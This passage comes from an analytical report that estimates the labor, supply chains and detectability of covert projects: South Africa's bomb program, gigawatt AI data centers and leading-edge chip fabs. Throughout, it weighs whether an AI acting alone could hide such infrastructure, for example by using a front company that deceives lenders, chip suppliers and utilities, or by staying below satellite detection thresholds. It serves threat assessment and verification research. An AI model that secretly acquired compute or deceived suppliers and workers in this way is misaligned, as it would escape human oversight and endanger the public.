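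Aum's workers were believers, not hired staff, and the senior ones knew what they were making. Aum is therefore a better guide to how little labor a small attack takes than to how much labor someone could buy for one.

### How outsiders found out

By 1970, so many people and organizations knew about South Africa's enrichment project that the government announced it publicly as a commercial venture, and from then on had to hide only its purpose.

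Foreign governments discovered the weapons side of South Africa's nuclear program in 1977. A Soviet satellite detected preparations at a test site in the Kalahari Desert, and American intelligence quickly confirmed them. On August 28, the *Washington Post* quoted an American official who was 99% certain that South Africa was preparing an atomic test. France, which was building a nuclear power station for South Africa, warned of grave consequences. South Africa abandoned the site that month.

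The Soviet Union may have known sooner. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval commander who spied for the Soviets, told Albright that Soviet officials gave the Americans evidence of the program at a meeting in 1976. He said one option the Soviets raised was a military strike on the enrichment plant, but the Americans rejected it. Gerhardt was not at the meeting and heard about it from a Russian.

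Discovery stopped South Africa's test, but the program continued for another twelve years. Foreign intelligence agencies remained interested. Enger cites a 1983 American report that dated the start of the weapons program to 1973. In September 1979, an American satellite recorded a double flash, like that of a nuclear explosion, over the ocean near a South African island. An expert panel thought it was probably not a nuclear explosion, and Stumpf denied any South African involvement, but the question remains open.

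The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, had no access to the enrichment plant while South Africa was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa joined in July 1991, and the first inspection team arrived in November, two months after South Africa removed the last fissile material from its dismantled bombs. The inspectors soon suspected a past weapons program, because South Africa had declared a large stock of weapons-grade material and Western intelligence had told them about a building that South Africa was not obliged to declare. They had to keep their suspicions confidential, but details leaked to the press, and the African National Congress (ANC), the main opposition movement, pressed the government to explain. De Klerk acknowledged that pressure when he disclosed the program.

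Confirming that South Africa had declared everything took much longer. The IAEA appointed a team of senior safeguards staff, who met South African officials five times between December 1991 and August 1992 and asked for the plants' historical records. Stumpf says that the inspectors spent 21 months comparing operating records with the declared output before they reached a positive verdict in September 1993. A hostile government would have made their job harder, but South Africa's wanted to be believed and had offered access to any site within reason.

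Iraq was such a government. It was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared sites in the 1980s without finding the weapons program. Inspectors uncovered most of it only after the 1991 war, when the United Nations Security Council gave them much wider powers. In North Korea, by contrast, the IAEA's measurements in 1992 contradicted the government's declaration.

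Suppliers can also expose a program. In 2004, South African authorities arrested two men and charged them with trying to obtain enrichment equipment for Libya. The Pretoria study reports that both had long been linked to a company that, according to a state witness, imported equipment for South Africa's own program in the 1980s.

These cases cannot establish a detection rate, but they suggest that routine inspections of declared sites are poor at finding undeclared ones, and that much of the detection has come from satellites, spies, leaks and suppliers. South Africa had only a few hundred weapons staff, all carefully vetted and born in the country, yet two superpowers knew of its program within about six years.

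Former employees of the South African program became a risk after the work ended. In March 1994, 16 of them threatened to sell secrets to the highest bidder unless they received better severance terms, and Armscor obtained a court order to silence them. In the Pretoria survey, 71% of laid-off staff said they were very dissatisfied, compared with 6% of those who had resigned. An employer that cannot go to court without revealing itself would have to keep paying such people or trust them to stay quiet.

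Aum had no protection comparable to a state's. The Japanese police could arrest its leaders, a more serious threat than the embarrassment South Africa could face from the IAEA's findings. Aum remained free to attack again after killing several people with a nerve agent in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. But police raided its premises two days after the subway attack, and its weapons work ended.

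### Deterrent or decisive

South Africa's bombs did not give it an irreversible advantage over its rivals, and according to its officials, they were never meant to. In 1978, the government approved a three-stage strategy. At first, it would neither confirm nor deny having nuclear weapons. If Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it would privately tell certain Western governments about the weapons. If those governments still did not help, it would announce the weapons publicly or test one. The strategy never got past the first stage. Officials expected that using a bomb in war would bring massive international retaliation.

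These officials had an obvious reason to describe the weapons as harmless. Roger Jardine, who coordinated science policy for the ANC, and many others in the movement believed that the apartheid government would have used them against black Africans to preserve its rule. Even if they were right, the bombs could not have protected the government from the pressures that ended apartheid. Some South African officials thought that foreign intelligence had noticed renewed activity at the test site in the late 1980s, and that this had encouraged the superpowers to seek a Cuban withdrawal from Angola. If so, the weapons had real influence, but the evidence is thin. By 1989, with the Cubans leaving, the government regarded the arsenal as a liability and gave it up.

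Deterrence also depends on who owns the weapons. The South African government wanted Western help and feared retaliation because it had a country to lose. A group or an AI with no territory might fear retaliation less, and could do terrible damage with a single bomb. But the attack would not give it lasting control over anyone, and governments around the world would search for whoever was responsible.

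A larger arsenal might be decisive in some circumstances, but building one would mostly eliminate the savings in labor. At its peak, the South African program could make one or two warheads a year. Making 100 in a decade would take ten times the capacity of a program that made one a year. If staffing grew in proportion, ten enrichment plants like the pilot plant would need 2,500 operators, or 25,000 person-years over the decade, not counting the labor needed to build the plants, assemble the weapons and provide a way to deliver them.

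## Building a gigawatt AI data center

An AI data center houses the chips that train and run AI models, and the equipment that powers and cools them. Builders measure its size by the electrical power it can draw. Large data centers typically draw tens to hundreds of megawatts (MW), and sites of 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt, are starting to appear. In October 2025, OpenAI was building six sites in Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and Wisconsin under the name Stargate. Their planned capacity was nearly 7 gigawatts, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Says US Needs an Army of Construction Workers, Electricians* (2025). That is about 1.2 gigawatts per site, so a one-gigawatt project is close to the Stargate average.

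### Person-hours and headcount

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has modeled how much labor these projects take. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* assumes 5 person-years of on-site work per megawatt of data center, 6 per megawatt of new power generation, and 0.05 per megawatt for transmission lines. CSIS treats 1,800 hours as about 0.9 person-years, so its person-year is also 2,000 hours. For one gigawatt, its figures give:

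| Work on site | Person-years per MW | Person-years for 1 GW | Person-hours for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | 5 | 5,000 | 10 million |
| Power generation | 6 | 6,000 | 12 million |
| Transmission | 0.05 | 50 | 0.1 million |
| Total | 11.05 | 11,050 | 22.1 million |

Building a data center takes about 10,000 person-hours per megawatt if it can draw on existing power plants, and about 22,000 if it needs new ones. Neither figure includes the staff who run the site afterwards.

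CSIS chose these rates as inputs to a national model rather than measuring them at a building site, so they could easily be off by a factor of two. That would put the data center alone between 2,500 and 10,000 person-years. The Manhattan Project took 300,000, which is 30 to 120 times as many. With its power plants, a gigawatt site takes slightly more direct labor than South Africa's bombs, which took very roughly 6,000 to 10,000 person-years. But the data center's owner buys far more labor indirectly, through chips and machinery.

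The number of people on site depends on the schedule. The invented factory described earlier had a peak workforce about 1.5 times its average. If a data center's workforce rises and falls in the same way, and 4% of workers leave each month, 5,000 person-years would require:

| Construction time | Average workforce | Peak headcount | Cumulative hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5,000 | 7,700 | 10,100 |
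| Two years | 2,500 | 3,800 | 6,200 |
| Three years | 1,700 | 2,600 | 5,000 |

The number of hires could be higher than the industry's average turnover suggests, because a data center needs different trades at different stages and many assignments may be short.

OpenAI planned to spend more than $400 billion on Stargate over three years. If it finished all 7 gigawatts in that time, the six sites would employ about 11,700 people on average, not counting anyone building power plants.

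### The shortage of electricians

CSIS divides the work among ten occupations: electricians, line workers, pipefitters and cooling technicians, equipment operators, steelworkers and welders, laborers, supervisors, project managers, engineers, and office staff. An AI could probably do much of the design, scheduling and paperwork, but most of the rest is physical. If the AI's share were a fifth of the hours, which is only a guess, the human labor required would fall by 0.1 orders of magnitude.

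Electricians work about 1,800 hours per megawatt, or 18% of total labor hours. A gigawatt site therefore takes about 1.8 million electrician-hours, or 450 electricians working for two years. An ordinary office building takes 200 to 400 electrician-hours per megawatt. A rack of AI servers draws 40 to 50 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 in a conventional data center, and its wiring needs several layers of backup.

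A builder can't train these people in time for a two-year project. An electrician's apprenticeship lasts four to five years and includes about 2,000 hours of on-the-job training a year. Training 450 electricians would take 3.6 to 4.5 million hours, at least twice the hours they would then work on the site. Pipefitters and cooling technicians also train for four to five years. Laborers less often need a formal apprenticeship.

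An AI directing unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces, as Cotra imagines, might shorten this training. But licensing rules reserve work on live electrical equipment for fully trained electricians, so a contractor who wanted to look legitimate could not use unlicensed workers for it. A mistake can also cause an electrical fault that destroys millions of dollars' worth of computers.

The United States is already short of these workers. CSIS estimates that AI construction will require about 63,000 additional skilled workers by 2030 if the boom fades early, and more than 140,000 if it continues. This is on top of the growth the Bureau of Labor Statistics already expects, including 81,000 openings for electricians every year. According to CSIS, between a fifth and a quarter of construction workers are 55 or older, and many retire in their late fifties. If the boom continues, apprenticeship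 programs would have to expand by at least half.

Instructors are scarce too. An electrician with data center experience can earn $80,000 to $120,000 a year in the field, while teaching jobs often pay $50,000 to $70,000.

OpenAI made a more dramatic forecast, telling the White House that over five years the country would need the equivalent of 20% of its current skilled trades workforce to build data centers and energy infrastructure. The figure comes from an analysis OpenAI commissioned of its own construction plans. The company was asking for government help at the time, so it had a reason to emphasize the shortage. CSIS presents its own figures as sensitivity tests, not predictions.

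A rich employer could hire enough electricians for one site despite a national shortage by outbidding others. The site needs 450, less than 1% of the country's yearly openings. Outbidding can't solve the shortage for the whole industry, because each electrician who moves leaves a vacancy elsewhere. CSIS expects the worst shortages in particular regions, where a new site would compete with others for the same people. Other contractors and the unions there would probably notice an unknown employer hiring hundreds of electricians.

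### Chips, transformers and power

On-site labor is a small part of the cost. Stargate's budget comes to about $57 billion per gigawatt, and 5,000 person-years of on-site work at $100,000 each cost about $500 million, less than 1% of that budget. Even if each worker costs twice as much and the site needs new power plants, the share stays below 4%. Most of the money buys equipment, and therefore the labor embodied in it.

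Any figure for that embodied labor is a guess. Suppose suppliers receive $500,000 to $1 million for each year of a worker's time, which allows for the high profits of chip companies. Then $57 billion would pay for 57,000 to 114,000 person-years, or 11 to 23 times the work on site. If an AI had to supply this labor itself, the gap would widen by 1.1 to 1.4 orders of magnitude. This assumes the AI could work as efficiently as the existing suppliers, which already have factories and experience.

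The most important purchase is the chips. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, at about 130 MW, so one gigawatt would run about 770,000 of them. Newer chips do more computing for the same power but come from the same few suppliers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest chip patterns. A new customer can offer a high price, but these companies still have to decide whether to displace another customer's order, and adding production capacity takes time.

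Data center builders also have to wait for electrical equipment. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a security report that warned of long lead times for transformers and generators, most of which come from Chinese industry. A buyer can't shorten the wait by hiring more workers for its own site, because the equipment is made in someone else's factory.

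Power may be the hardest part to obtain. The United States added 51 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, so a one-gigawatt site would use about 2% of a year's additions even if all the new plants ran constantly. A site can wait for a connection to the public grid or install its own gas turbines, which only a limited number of factories make. Both options require permits.

AI companies' lobbying supports the view that these obstacles are partly outside a buyer's control. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, asked the US government to speed up permits and grid connections, support domestic production of turbines and grid components with loans, and stockpile both. OpenAI also asked for faster permits, and for national stockpiles of materials such as copper and aluminum. Both companies would save money if the government agreed, so their requests are not neutral evidence,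 but a lack of money was not their main obstacle.

CSIS notes that labor can become a bottleneck despite its low cost. If a shortage of electricians keeps a finished building from opening, hundreds of millions of dollars of investment sit idle. Crews can also be left waiting for a transformer, so an owner who pays for a larger workforce may just end up waiting earlier for the next delivery.

### What satellites can and cannot see

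A gigawatt data center draws about a hundred times as much power as the smallest ones that satellites can reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten put that threshold at 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100s. They base it on a test in which a program that classifies satellite images recognized every data center above 10 MW but missed four smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

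Cooling equipment is the main outward sign of a data center. A 10 MW data center can fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual for a building of that size. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of smaller ones. A 1 MW data center can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, which makes it much harder to distinguish from the outside.

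*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, describes other visible features of large sites. Data halls are usually the biggest buildings in the area. Rows of backup generators stand beside them, and a substation often handles power from the grid. Some sites, such as Stargate's Abilene campus in Texas, also have gas turbines. A September 2025 satellite image of the Abilene campus shows its main power equipment. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so journalists and competitors can use them as well as governments.

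Repeated images can show how construction progresses. FAS used them to follow the building of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In a second case study, it used images to identify the features of Colossus, the data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to the AI company xAI. The images did not always match the companies' announcements. Analysts could check an owner's cover story about the size or schedule of a site in the same way.

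Satellite images can't show what a data center's chips are computing. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that it is also hard to determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from images. FAS accepts that images don't show the chips but thinks they can still support broad estimates of capacity. It also notes that smaller data centers may be inside existing buildings and lack the features of a large campus.

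Electricity records are another source of evidence. Many factories, cryptocurrency mines and other businesses draw 10 MW around the clock, so a load of that size does not identify a data center. A gigawatt load is more distinctive, because even the largest of the 137 cryptocurrency sites identified by the US Energy Information Administration use only up to 500 MW. Scher and Thiergart mention that some naval reactors generate up to a few hundred megawatts, so a government might be able to power a secret site off the grid. A gigawatt would take several such reactors, and a private buyer would have no access to them.

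*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) quotes the judgment that intelligence services would probably detect another state building any significant undeclared nuclear facility. South Africa's and Iraq's programs show that detection is not certain, since inspectors missed much of Iraq's before 1991. However, neither country had to hide the cooling equipment that a gigawatt data center needs, and a private owner is very unlikely to be able to hide the existence of such a site.

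A data center's purpose would be much easier to hide. Companies already build these sites for ordinary commercial reasons, and an electrician does the same work whether the site will serve chatbots or a secret project. Thousands of workers could therefore work on a secret project without knowing it, and no one would have to lie to them about their own tasks. The front company would, however, have to deceive its lenders, its chip suppliers and the utility that connects it to the grid. The project would cost roughly $57 billion, which would make the company one of their largest customers and give them good reason to find out who was behind it.

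### Tracing the chips

The supply of chips limits secret computing even at sites that satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, to estimate how many chips can be traced:

| AI chips worldwide | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China, company unknown | 1.1 million | 6% |
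| Other owners, including smaller known companies | 3.4 million | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 million | 100% |

They think that much of the untraced remainder could be attributed with more work, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which is how many a gigawatt site would need at their rate of 1 MW per 1,000 H100s. To fill a single site, a secret project would therefore have to gather nearly all of these chips, presumably from many owners.

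Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI set out to catalog the largest and most visible data centers and found sites holding 15% of the world's AI chips. The catalog wasn't meant to be complete, and many of the other 85% could be found through building permits, sales records and employees.

Large numbers of chips can escape official controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that traders smuggled the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, in violation of US export rules. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations directly support nearly 300,000, and the rest of the estimate allows for undetected smuggling.

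Even the median figure would not quite fill a gigawatt site. At 1 to 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 660,000 H100s would draw 660 to 860 MW. The smuggling also took several years and served a market with strong demand for chips. It is evidence that smugglers can evade export controls, but not that one hidden buyer could acquire so many chips without attracting attention.

Hidden sites well below a gigawatt are more plausible. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed data centers with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they consider the upper end difficult. Such a site would draw roughly 10 to 130 MW. At CSIS's rate, building one would take 50 to 650 person-years, though small sites may need more labor per megawatt because some tasks take as much work at a small site as at a large one.

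Money and chips would be bigger obstacles than labor for the smallest of these sites. At Stargate's cost per megawatt, a 10 MW data center would cost about $570 million, and it would need a supplier for 10,000 chips, which is only about 0.05% of the world's AI chips. Splitting a gigawatt data center into a hundred such sites would make each one harder to detect, but it would not reduce the total number of chips or workers needed.

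### Secret computing by a state

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, examined how much computing power a government could hide. It did this for *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to control AI development jointly. They take control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move them to data centers both can inspect.

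The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% for a cheating state to hide. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a contributor to the scenario, explains that most chips are in giant data centers that are hard to conceal. Investigators would find the others through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The group calculates that a state using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a self-accelerating improvement in AI that gave it a decisive advantage.

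About 300,000 chips, or 1.5% of today's 20.2 million, would draw 300 to 400 MW. At CSIS's rate, housing them would take about 1,500 to 2,000 person-years of construction. These figures are only illustrative, because the agreement in the scenario comes later, when there would be more chips. Astral Codex Ten applies the 1.5% to all chips in one passage and to China's chips in another. If it refers only to China's, the number of hidden chips would be much smaller.

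The estimate depends on both governments cooperating in the search. Without an agreement, suppliers might not open all their records, and nobody would have to declare where their chips were. Epoch AI's median estimate is that about 3% of the world's chips have already been smuggled, although a determined search might find many of them. The United States could also improve its own monitoring. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's cooperation.

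An AI acting alone might face a less thorough search than the one in the scenario, but it would have far fewer means of hiding. A state can divert chips it already owns, order a power company to keep quiet, and use its security services to protect the site. An AI would have to buy the chips or take them from their owners, and it could not order anyone to keep its secret. The 1.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what an AI could hide by itself, and is probably too high if anyone is looking.

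It is unclear how much a large workforce would raise the risk of exposure. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that smaller facilities leave fewer traces partly because they employ fewer people. Scher and Thiergart include leaks, spies and whistleblowers among the ways to find secret data centers, and think governments could start using these methods within a year. But these studies don't estimate the chance that any one worker will reveal a project.

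The Manhattan Project had about one leak investigation for every 300 to 400 people hired. At that rate, a data center with 6,200 hires would have 16 to 21 leak investigations. The comparison is weak, though, because Manhattan Project workers knew their jobs were secret, while most people building an apparently ordinary data center would not know its real purpose. Leaks would have to come from the few who knew or suspected it, such as managers at the front company or a supplier who had checked the customer's background.

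## Building a leading-edge chip fab

A fab makes chips by building up patterned layers on discs of silicon called wafers. A secret data center needs chips, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions monitoring fabs as one way to start tracking AI chips. A secret fab would escape that monitoring, so a hidden AI project would have good reason to want one.

The site TSMC is building in Phoenix, Arizona, is unusually well documented because the US government subsidized it. TSMC reports that it first planned to spend $12 billion there and now plans to spend $265 billion. The figures below mostly concern the first three fabs, which account for about $65 billion of that.

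### The workforce

TSMC bought 1,129 acres of undeveloped desert in December 2020. It began building the first fab in April 2021 and the second in February 2022, according to NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024). When crews finished the frame of the second fab, nearly 12,000 trade workers were on the site each day, according to TSMC Arizona's president (AZ Big Media's *TSMC Arizona tops out second Phoenix fab*). These workers come largely from the same trades that build data centers.

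The engineering company Exyte, which has worked on almost 300 fabs, estimates that building a large one takes 30 to 40 million hours of labor, according to the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest. That is 15,000 to 20,000 person-years. It is three to four times the on-site labor needed to build a gigawatt data center without its power plants, and about a twentieth to a fifteenth of the labor that went into the Manhattan Project.

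The Arizona headcount gives a rough check on this estimate. If 12,000 was the peak, and the peak was about 1.5 times the average as in the invented factory, some 7,800 people worked there on average. TSMC had finished building the second fab by 2025, according to the market research firm TrendForce. Four years of work at that average comes to about 31,000 person-years for two fabs, or 15,500 each. The method is too rough to expect such close agreement, because the crews also put up shared buildings and the second fab still needed most of its machines.

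Installing those machines probably adds to Exyte's figure. At Intel's site in Arizona, NIST expected the installation to need up to 1,950 additional workers.

The number of people who ever work on the site is less certain. CHIPS for America's *TSMC Arizona Community Impact Report* (2024) forecasts more than 20,000 "unique accumulated construction jobs" for the three fabs. At Exyte's rate, three fabs take 45,000 to 60,000 person-years, so 20,000 people would have to stay two to three years each. The number could well be higher, particularly if the estimate leaves out crews who left before the government made its award.

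Running a fab takes fewer people than building one, but it needs them every year. TSMC's first Phoenix fab employed 3,000 people in May 2025, and the company expected to need 6,000 once the third opened, according to Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025). That suggests each fab needs 2,000 to 3,000 person-years of labor a year, or 4 to 6 million hours. NIST had estimated only 3,250 workers for all three fabs. Over the roughly 25 years the machines should last, operating one fab would take 50,000 to 75,000 person-years, several times the labor of building it.

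Many of these jobs are open to beginners. TSMC doesn't require its technicians to have a college degree, and it pays to train them. Axios reports that the company needs to recruit people who had never considered the industry, such as food-service workers. An AI that could pay and train ordinary workers could staff a good part of a fab.

### Why Arizona took so long

The first fab reached volume production in the last quarter of 2024, about 43 months after construction began. TSMC usually needs about two years in Taiwan. Estimates of the general difference between the two countries vary widely. Exyte counts from permitting and design to the start of production. According to TrendForce, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, studied 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020 and counted from groundbreaking.

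| | United States | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Exyte, including permits and design | 38 months | about 20 months |
| CSET average, from groundbreaking | 24 months | 22 months |
| TSMC's first Arizona fab, from groundbreaking | about 43 months | |

Paperwork is part of the discrepancy, but CSET's count leaves out any that comes before construction. TSMC's Arizona site needed more than 600 permits, and CSET's *No Permits No Fabs* recommends that governments help companies get permits faster. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* also blames the American practice of not building around the clock. But permits needed before groundbreaking cannot account for the 43 months in Arizona, because TSMC started construction four months after buying the land.

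Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte says experience is one of the main reasons. He says Taiwanese construction drawings leave out half of what a Western drawing contains because crews who build fabs every day don't need it. By his figures, building in the West also costs twice as much, although the machines cost about the same.

TSMC gave a similar account of its Arizona project in 2023, when it was installing the most advanced equipment. It said it needed "skilled expertise" and sent more specialists from Taiwan, according to Construction Briefing's *Taiwanese chip firm sends more workers to speed up construction*. More than 1,000 skilled workers came in all. Aaron Butler, who heads the council of Arizona's building unions, disputed TSMC's claim in Tom's Hardware's *AZ Union Fires Back at TSMC's 'Offensive' Claims of Unskilled U.S. Workers*. He pointed out that local workers had built fabs for Intel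 for 40 years, and he accused TSMC of using the delay as an excuse to bring in cheaper labor.

Both sides had money at stake. Butler is probably right that Arizona had people who could build a fab, but few of them are likely to have built one for TSMC before. Inexperience can't fully explain delays, since Intel and Samsung also missed their original dates for new American plants. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* attributes the Arizona delay to labor problems, rising costs and cultural barriers, and reports that TSMC expects later fabs there to take about two years to build, now that it knows which contractors are reliable. If they do, that would be good evidence that inexperience had slowed it down.

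If 1,000 of the specialists stayed for two years, they supplied 2,000 person-years, only about a tenth of the labor one fab takes. But a buyer who could hire everyone else still could not have built a fab without them.

Exyte's hours would require an average of 4,700 to 6,300 workers on the American schedule of 38 months, and 9,000 to 12,000 on the Taiwanese schedule of 20 months. The Taiwanese figure would be lower if experienced crews also need fewer hours.

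### What process engineers know

A new fab at first produces many chips that don't work. The share that do is called the yield, and a long process makes it very sensitive to small faults. Suppose making a chip takes 1,000 steps and each step ruins one chip in a thousand:

yield = 0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

If each step ruined only one chip in 10,000, the yield would be 90%. At a yield of 37%, the fab would need almost two and a half times the wafers and machine time to make the same number of good chips.

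Process engineers have to find which steps cause defects. They look at where the bad chips are on the wafer, because a ring of failures near the edge suggests different causes from failures scattered at random. They also compare wafers that passed through different machines of the same type. Then they change a setting and run a test batch. A wafer can spend about three months in a leading-edge fab, so a change to an early step may take that long to show up in finished chips, although measurements along the way give earlier clues. Adding engineers can increase the number of tests run in parallel without making each test much shorter.

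This knowledge is hard to write down. A recipe lists the settings that worked, but usually not the hundreds that failed or what the failures looked like. It can also stop working when a machine wears or a supplier slightly changes a chemical. An engineer who has seen the same pattern of failures before may know within an hour what to check, while others have to work through the possibilities.

TSMC owns the recipes for its chips but doesn't rely on them alone when it builds a new fab. NIST describes TSMC's "copy exact" method, under which the Arizona fabs reproduce a plant in Tainan, Taiwan, as closely as the site and local rules allow. TSMC tries to use the same models of machine and the same suppliers of materials. Copying a plant this closely preserves details that matter, even if nobody knows which ones they are.

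TSMC brought experience to its Arizona fab by moving workers from Taiwan. They made up about half of the fab's 2,200 employees, according to Tom's Hardware's *50% of TSMC's Arizona employees are from Taiwan, despite recent controversies*. The Commerce Department said that early yields matched those of similar fabs in Taiwan, in a statement reported by Supply Chain Connect. The department was announcing its own subsidy and gave no numbers, but if the claim is right, TSMC succeeded in transferring the experience.

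Arizona therefore supports a modest version of Lee's view that a fab's knowledge is in particular people's heads. It doesn't show how long a team without those people would have taken, because TSMC never tried that. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reports that TSMC has more than 83,000 employees, 87% of them in Taiwan, so a buyer looking for this experience would have to recruit mostly from TSMC's workforce there. Whether an AI could do without such people is discussed later, in the comparison of individual cases.

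### One machine and its suppliers

A large fab contains about 2,000 machines, and the hardest to replace is the lithography machine that prints the finest patterns. Lithography machines shine patterned light onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and other machines then etch the pattern into the layer below. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, because its very short wavelength can print smaller details. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines.

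Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes how an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine works. A laser hits molten tin 50,000 times a second and turns it into plasma at 200,000 degrees Celsius. The plasma gives off light, which mirrors focus onto the wafer. The German optics company Carl Zeiss supplies the mirrors, each of which takes months to make. ASML's most advanced model weighs 180 tons, is about the size of a school bus and costs around $250 million. Its supply chain also includes American laser systems, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre.

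ASML had a working prototype in 2001, then spent nearly two decades and billions of euros on research before chips made with the machines went on sale in 2019. If a year of an engineer's work costs €200,000, every billion euros pays for 5,000 person-years. Three billion would pay for 15,000, which equals the low end of Exyte's range for building a whole fab. Zeiss and the other suppliers also did their own development work.

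A fab still depends on ASML after its machines are delivered, because they need servicing, and governments can restrict servicing as well as sales. An owner who obtained a machine in secret would have to let ASML's technicians into the building or find other people with the same knowledge.

A fab also needs a continuous supply of materials. McKinsey estimates that wafers, gases, light-sensitive coatings and other consumables make up 25% of the lifetime cost of production at a fab in Taiwan. Equipment makes up about 35%, construction 10 to 15%, and maintenance and labor together at most 20%. A secret fab would therefore need cooperative suppliers for as long as it ran.

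### Buying the machines or reproducing them

Exyte puts the total investment in a large fab at more than $20 billion, including $4 to 6 billion for the building. TSMC's first three fabs cost about the same, at nearly $22 billion each. That leaves roughly $15 billion per fab, mostly for machines. If suppliers receive $500,000 to $1 million per person-year of work, as assumed for data centers, making the machines takes 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, about one to two times the construction labor.

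A buyer shut out of the market would also have to repeat much of the development work, for lithography machines and for those that deposit, etch and measure each layer. China appears to have put 12,000 to 60,000 person-years into EUV lithography so far, without a finished product, as described below. If all the other machines together took four times as much labor as lithography, which is only a guess, reproducing the full set would take 60,000 to 300,000 person-years, the upper end of which equals the labor of the Manhattan Project. That would be 3 to 20 times the work on site and would widen the gap by 0.6 to 1.3 orders of magnitude.

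This work would be hard to do in secret. ASML sells its EUV lithography machines to a handful of chipmakers, such as TSMC, Intel and Samsung, and needs government permission to export them. It knows who its customers are, and says it has never sold one of the machines to a customer in China. An unfamiliar buyer asking for several would attract attention throughout the industry.

The fab itself would also be conspicuous. NIST estimates that each Arizona fab will use 2.85 gigawatt-hours of electricity a day at full production, an average of about 119 MW. That is far above the 10 MW at which satellites can reliably find data centers, though a fab would have different outward signs. The first fab alone needs nearly 4.8 million gallons of city water a day. As with a data center, a front company could hide the fab's purpose more easily than its existence.

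### China's attempt to replace the chain

China has tried to make advanced chips without free access to Western machines, and it has far more money and people than a covert private buyer could expect. In 2018, the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block sales of EUV machines to China. According to Reuters, a six-year government effort produced a prototype EUV machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. Huawei coordinates a network of firms and state institutes with thousands of engineers.

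If "thousands" means between 2,000 and 10,000 people working full time for six years, they have supplied 12,000 to 60,000 person-years. The number of engineers probably grew over the period, which would lower the total, and some may work on other parts of chipmaking. But this estimate excludes the work of the people who trained them and the labor in the ASML parts they used.

The Chinese government bought some of the missing experience. It offered semiconductor experts abroad signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000, and it recruited former ASML engineers, including the company's former head of light source technology. People familiar with the project told Reuters that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. China also has about 100 recent graduates taking apart and reassembling parts from older ASML machines while a camera at each desk records their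 work. Such recordings make Cotra's view that AI developers will find ways to capture tacit knowledge look more plausible, but the graduates still needed real parts to practice on.

By December 2025, the prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. It filled almost an entire factory floor because the team could not match ASML's compact design and made the machine much larger to increase its power. The main problem was the mirrors, because the project could not get optics like those from Zeiss. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even 2030 would be only about 11 years after the recruitment drive began in 2019. ASML took 18 years to get from its prototype to chips on the market, so China may save a good deal of time by starting with a known design and experienced people.

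China has made more progress with an older technology. In July 2026, the state-owned company Aishengna was starting to mass-produce immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, according to a source quoted in Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. DUV light has a longer wavelength than EUV, but chipmakers can use it for some advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The source said the machines needed further testing and were far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan cautioned that producing a few machines is different from producing ones that work reliably over thousands of wafer runs. The EUV machine was still years from production.

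Some recruits at the Shenzhen laboratory worked under false names, even among former colleagues, and Huawei kept its semiconductor teams from knowing about one another's work. Even so, several people described the project to Reuters within a year of the prototype's completion. These disclosures did not stop the government-funded work, just as leaks did not stop the Manhattan Project. By the upper estimate, a private buyer exposed at the same stage would have used tens of thousands of person-years of labor on a machine that had not yet made a chip.

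## Large work bought under a false purpose: the Glomar Explorer and Operation Spiderweb

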